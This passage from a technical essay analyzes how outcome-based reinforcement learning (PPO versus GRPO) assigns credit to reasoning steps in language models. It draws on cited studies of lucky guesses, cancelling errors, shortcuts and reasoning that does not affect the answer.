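| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tied from 1,024 | Tied from 256 |
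| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tied from 2,048 | Tied from 2,048 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. These results agree with the theory because GRPO needed larger batches on longer tasks, and heavy bootstrapping was the first to lose its advantage.

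Much of the critic's benefit may come from subtracting its estimate as a baseline, without bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with light bootstrapping at every batch size. A better baseline can also reduce the number of rollouts needed when there is no critic. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) attributes training collapse on long tasks to exploding gradient variance. Its method calculates a separate baseline for each token from an estimate of how large the gradient has become up to that point. With groups of four rollouts, the method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens.

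A critic also needs computation. In terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched the performance of GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours versus 342). With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO's performance while using 18% to 29% less computation. Critics were therefore most useful when the budget was small. They could become more useful as tasks get longer, because generating rollouts already took about 80% of GRPO's computation in these tasks.

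The evidence for language models is weaker than it looks from the number of runs. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, and the mathematics and terminal tasks differ in much more than length. The critics also received information that the policy didn't, including reference solutions in mathematics and the grading tests in terminal tasks. Without this information, a critic would probably predict values less accurately, and GRPO might then match critic-based training with smaller batches.

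## When a step with high value is not a correct step

A step's value is the probability that the current model, continuing from that step, reaches an answer the checker accepts. Logical validity matters only through its effect on that probability. On average, training therefore favors a false step if the model is more likely to reach an accepted answer after it than after the alternatives, and discourages a valid step if the model is less likely to do so.

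### Five hard cases

Suppose the model has two options at a prefix. It takes one with probability $\pi$, after which it succeeds with probability $Q$, and otherwise takes the other, after which it succeeds with probability $Q'$. The prefix value is $\pi Q + (1-\pi)Q'$, so the advantage of the first option is

$$A = (1-\pi)(Q - Q').$$

Its sign depends only on which option succeeds more often. The table applies this formula to five cases with invented numbers.

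| Step | Probability of the step | Success after it | Success after the alternative | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rule that gives the right number | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.90 | +0.06 |
| Valid method the model can't finish | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Guess among four options | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Second error that cancels an earlier one | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| Slip that the model usually repairs | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

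A model can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, a false rule that gives the right answer here by coincidence. Proper division gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so the false rule has a positive advantage and the valid method a slightly negative one. On 26/64, the rule gives 2/4 instead of 13/32, so its advantage is strongly negative. Training on many fractions would therefore discourage the rule, but the model would learn it if trained only on a few fractions where it works.

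Some false claims have no effect on the answer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution in which a model looks for the largest proper factor of 54,321. The model finds that 54,321 = 3 × 18,107 and says 18,107 is prime, although it equals 19 × 953. The answer is still 18,107, because the largest proper factor is always the number divided by its smallest prime factor, here 3. Unless the false claim affects what the model writes next, its advantage is zero, so the outcome reward does nothing to remove it.

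A valid method has a negative advantage if the model can't yet carry it through. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyzes this case in a simplified model that picks one of several ready-made skills at each step and trains only on solutions with accepted answers. The average update favors a skill if success is more likely with it than without it, which means its advantage is positive. If the correct skill has a clear enough edge at each step, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Without that edge, training can settle on a wrong sequence even though the model can represent the right one. Barzilai et al. prove that this can happen on very simple problems if the starting model is poor.

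The guess has a positive advantage because the model's reasoning succeeds less often than chance. However, deciding to guess is a different step from naming a particular letter. On a question whose answer is B, writing "B" has a value of 1 whatever came before it. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model wrongly treats two magnets with facing south poles as attracting each other, but still picks the correct option, B. A faulty argument is much more likely to reach the correct answer by luck when there are only a few options than when the answer is a particular number.

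*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) gives a real example of two errors that cancel. The task in a competition problem is to find the largest number that is less than $BD^2$ for every rhombus $ABCD$ centered at the origin with its corners on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$. The model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square, for which $BD^2$ would be 960. But it also places a corner at $(a/2, a/2)$, where $a$ is the length of the diagonal, and this second mistake halves the result to 480, the right answer.

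A model can make a false assumption and still reach the right answer if a second mistake cancels the first. After the false assumption, a correct calculation leads to a wrong answer unless the model goes back and drops the assumption. The second mistake therefore has a large positive advantage, and the correct calculation has a negative one. The assumption can have a positive advantage too. If the second mistake follows it 30% of the time and all other continuations fail, the assumption has a value of 0.3, which may be higher than the model's success rate with a sound approach.

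In the last case, the model catches its slip 95% of the time and then succeeds as often as if it had not made the slip. The slip has a small negative advantage, which approaches zero as the model corrects such slips more reliably. The advantage could become positive if, for instance, an odd-looking result led the model to recheck the whole solution and find other mistakes.

### Changes of sign during training

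The value of a step depends on what the model does afterwards, so it changes as the model learns. Suppose the model learns to finish the valid method 70% of the time, while the alternative still succeeds 40% of the time. The valid method's advantage goes from −0.24 to +0.24, although the text of the step is the same. But until its success rate passes 40%, training on this problem makes the valid method rarer, so the model gets less practice at finishing it. The model may have to learn the missing skill from other problems.

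If the model's reasoning improves from 15% to 65% success, the advantage of guessing falls from +0.05 to −0.20. The false rule for fractions is harder to train away. Even if proper division becomes 99% reliable, the rule's advantage is only −0.0075, because the two methods nearly always give the same answer.

Consistent with this account, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that flawed reasoning was most common among right answers to problems the solver rarely got right. They used a model with 32 billion parameters to check the reasoning. When they gave right answers reached by flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly at first but ended up higher than with ordinary training.

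One method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. When most rollouts fail, the group's mean reward is below 0, so a flawed success has a positive coefficient. Once somewhat more than half the rollouts succeed, the mean is above 0 and the coefficient becomes negative. This is meant to let flawed solutions help the model get started but lose credit later, even on problems where outcome reward alone would have kept reinforcing them.

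### Credit for guessed answers

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO gives too much credit to lucky guesses. They write a prompt's success rate as

$$r + (1-r)\,g,$$

where $r$ is the probability that the model reasons its way to the right answer, and $g$ is the probability that it gets the answer right otherwise. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a coefficient of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. A guess gets the same large coefficient as a sound solution, and they conclude that this steers the model toward guessing.

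The example is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from their formula. As the analysis of standard-deviation division showed, the average coefficient of a step has the same sign as the step's success rate minus the prompt's. This also holds for any kind of rollout. Guesses succeed with probability $g$, and

$$g - \big(r + (1-r)g\big) = -r(1-g),$$

which is never positive. With $r = 0.2$ and $g = 0.25$, the prompt's success rate is 0.4, and half of all right answers are guesses. Before any division, a lucky guess gets +0.6 and an unlucky one −0.4. Since three quarters of guesses are unlucky, the average is −0.15. For guessing to gain credit on average, the alternative has to do worse than guessing. This can happen if failed reasoning usually ends in a confident wrong answer.

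Lucky guesses add noise, and they are possible even in mathematics with free-form answers. Wang and colleagues sorted the 7,399 usable problems of a standard training set by the form of their answers. Almost 56% have answers from what they consider a small set, such as the integers from −10 to 10. But they also count the integers from −100 to 100 as a small set, and a random guess there is right only 0.5% of the time. Averaged over all the problems, their success rates for random guessing come to about 1.5%.

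Always answering "2" would score 2.69%. The 20.6% reported for random guessing among the ten most common answers must be the share of problems that those ten answers cover, because none of them is right more than 2.69% of the time. A random guess among the ten would score about 2%.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives each correct rollout a coefficient of 1 and each wrong rollout minus the number of correct rollouts divided by the number of wrong ones. In a mixed group, this multiplies all of GRPO's coefficients by the same number. Ignoring length division, the average update at a prompt therefore still points in the same direction, and the credit for guessing relative to reasoning is unchanged. SignBalance does change the weight of each prompt. With groups of 16, the weight is about 1.05 at a success rate of 5%, 2 at 50% and nearly 5 at 80%, so the method mainly gives more weight to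 prompts that the model already solves often.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 36.6% on eight benchmarks with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, including 6.3 points on SAT mathematics, while accuracy fell by 3 points on the free-form MATH-500 benchmark. All the SAT scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the gain was only four more correct answers. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. The reweighting may well help, but the results don't show that it helps by removing credit for guesses.

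### A theorem about correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues make the most direct case that outcome reward teaches correct reasoning. Their theorem is about whole chains of reasoning rather than steps. It assumes that a solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, and that its reasoning is either correct, meaning "logically accurate and complete", or incorrect. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that incorrect reasoning does.

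The theorem has two further premises. One is that $\alpha > \beta$, which they call logical coherence and attribute to what the model learned in pretraining. The other is that groups are large enough for the group's mean and standard deviation to match their expected values, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, with $\sigma$ above zero. The expected reward is

$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta.$$

Subtracting $\mu$ from the expected reward of each class and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the average GRPO advantages:

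$$\text{correct: } \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

Because $\alpha > \beta$, the expected advantage is positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning whenever both kinds occur. For example, if $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, then $\mu = 0.38$ and $\sigma \approx 0.485$, and the advantages are about +0.87 and −0.37. The paper says that GRPO therefore makes correct reasoning more likely, so that $p$ "increases monotonically".

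The premise about large groups isn't needed for the signs, because with right-or-wrong rewards the group size affects only the magnitudes.

Whether $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ depends on the problem and the checker. A complete and accurate solution nearly always contains the right answer, so $\alpha$ should be close to 1 if the checker works. It can be lower if the model misreports its result, as in the solution about 54,321, where the model found the right number and then chose the wrong letter. The premise fails if the reference answer is wrong, because correct reasoning then receives no reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may also fail when a bias from pretraining produces right answers, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

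The premise is much less secure for a single step. The theorem relies on classifying a solution after it is finished, but the model chooses a valid method before anyone knows whether the rest of the solution will be sound. In the table of hard cases, the valid method succeeds 10% of the time and the alternative succeeds 40% of the time, so a proof that complete, correct solutions gain credit doesn't imply that valid steps do.

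### Flawed solutions that gain credit

The averages $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also hide differences within each class. In the next example, some flawed solutions use a shortcut that usually works, and the rest almost always fail.

| Kind of solution | Share | Success rate | Average GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 0.30 | 0.95 | +0.92 |
| Flawed, with a shortcut that usually works | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.82 |
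| Other flawed reasoning | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| All flawed reasoning together | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.39 |

Flawed reasoning as a class loses credit, consistent with the theorem. But the shortcut gains almost as much credit as correct reasoning, because it also scores well above the prompt's average of 0.49.

The last step of the proof, which infers steady growth of $p$ from a positive average advantage, also has a gap. In the earlier example with three options, the unusual method lost probability despite having the largest advantage. If only this method is sound, then $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is about 0.55, so the premise holds, but $p$ still falls.

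The argument also requires $\alpha$ to stay above $\beta$ throughout training. Wen and colleagues expect the gap to widen as reasoning becomes sounder and lucky successes rarer. Training on outcomes can instead narrow it, because among flawed solutions it reinforces those that reach the right answer. If training removed the "other" flawed solutions from the example and left the remaining two kinds in their original ratio of 3 to 2, accuracy would rise from 49% to 93%, but $\beta$ would rise from 0.29 to 0.90 and the gap would shrink from 0.66 to 0.05.

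By then, the shortcut's advantage would be −0.12 and correct reasoning's would be only +0.08. Correct reasoning would still have an edge, but a much weaker one. Accuracy would have nearly doubled, but the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning would have fallen only from 42% to about 39%.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

To measure reasoning separately, Wen and colleagues adapted Pass@K, a common metric that gives the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K (CoT for "chain of thought"), requires at least one attempt to have both the right answer and correct reasoning. They compared the model Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning.

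With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary Pass@K and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The 2025 AIME result is the most informative because the competition took place after the original model's training data ended.

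They also repeated the training and examined the model during it. Among solutions with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose slowly from the first updates onward. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with correct reasoning.

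All of this depends on a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution three times. Repeated checks reduce random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time. With many attempts, even rare mistakes matter. Suppose 5% of attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of these. Over 1,024 attempts, there would be a 40% chance that the judge accepts at least one flawed solution, and the problem would then count as solved even if none of the solutions were sound.

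Such mistakes would probably help the original model more, since it produced more flawed successes, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. But the judge also had to flag missing steps. If the original model's valid solutions were terser, the judge may have rejected more of them, which would exaggerate the lead. The researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but people miss errors too, as Wang and colleagues did when they called the reasoning about 54,321 correct.

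Ding and colleagues found less progress on a smaller model. Before reinforcement learning, 20% to 40% of correct answers from three models had flawed reasoning. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The two studies used different models and judges, and these percentages depend heavily on the judge. Ding and colleagues noticed that many judge models marked solutions as flawed for trivial reasons, such as leaving a fraction unsimplified.

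The theorem isn't contradicted if the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while that share stays at 30%, correct answers with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and correct answers with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 24%.

Flawed reasoning may last longest on difficult problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in solutions with correct answers. Reasoning quality was lower on problems the model seldom solved at the start, and it stayed low throughout training on the ones the model failed to learn. Training only on easier problems didn't raise it either. The model's correct solutions to these hard problems may have come from shortcuts that don't carry over to other attempts, which would explain why rewarding them taught the model so little.

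### Accuracy without useful reasoning

Correct reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and matrix manipulation, and compared two measures before and after training.

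The *causal importance* measure cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. It compares the probability of the model's final answer at each cut with its probability after the complete reasoning, and averages the differences. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer without most of the text.

To measure *sufficiency*, the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o mini, work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match.

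Training generally raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across tasks, gains in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with gains in sufficiency but only 0.17 with gains in causal importance, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

On many tasks, the model may not have needed to reason in writing. Yu and colleagues tested this by training models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about 5 points better on average than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason did 18 points better.

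Outcome reward doesn't fix reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Such reasoning has an advantage of zero, like the stock phrase in the earlier example, so the reward only improves the model's ability to answer without it.

The measures have limits. If the model finds the answer halfway through and spends the rest of the text checking it, the later cuts make almost no difference, and causal importance falls by about half. A lower score can therefore reflect more checking rather than less reasoning. Sufficiency doesn't require the answer to be right or every step to be present. The comparison with direct answers is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on either measure.

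Two changes to training raised both causal importance and sufficiency. The first was to train the model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which raised both with little effect on final accuracy. This works because it changes what a step's value measures. Steps that make the reasoning more useful now increase the expected reward.

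### A strategy that didn't carry over

Even a sound method that the model really uses may not work when the problem changes. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find two different inputs that make a function produce a given output. They used 18 functions, each of which can produce the same output from several inputs, and the outputs had four to six digits. Trying candidates by brute force was logically valid but inefficient.

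The model was then tested on new functions. On problems otherwise like those in training, it worked out the inputs step by step 85% of the time and reached about 90% accuracy. On three harder sets, which had longer outputs or functions that change the length of the string, it did so less than half the time and mostly fell back on brute force. Accuracy was 6% on functions that change the length. Most failures were loops in which the model kept trying digits until it ran out of tokens. A language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 sampled solutions.

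Their proposition about progress explains why derivation earned credit on the training problems, but not how the model will behave on other prompts. Brute force becomes far less effective as strings get longer, since there are 10,000 four-digit strings and 10 billion ten-digit strings. The model had received no rewards on problems with longer strings, so its updates did not reflect this drop in value. A simple classifier could also predict the model's strategy from its internal state at the start of the reasoning, before it had written anything about the function. The model may therefore have chosen its strategy largely out of habit.

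Derivation became more common when half the training problems were functions with exactly one valid input. Its share on the length-changing functions averaged 93% over three pairs of runs, compared with 48% without this change. Pang and Wang argue that having a single valid input makes brute force less likely to succeed, which widens the difference in value between derivation and brute force. Adding more functions with several valid inputs had no such effect, so variety alone is an unlikely explanation. Reducing the maximum solution length or adding constraints on the digits also made derivation more common, as their explanation predicts.

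Average accuracy on the length-changing functions rose from 5% to 22%, a much smaller increase than in the use of derivation. When three quarters of the training problems had a single valid input, the model used derivation more often than with an even mix but was less accurate. In one failure, it correctly worked out the conditions that six digits had to satisfy and solved the first few. It then wrote that it would solve the others "similarly" and gave two wrong answers.
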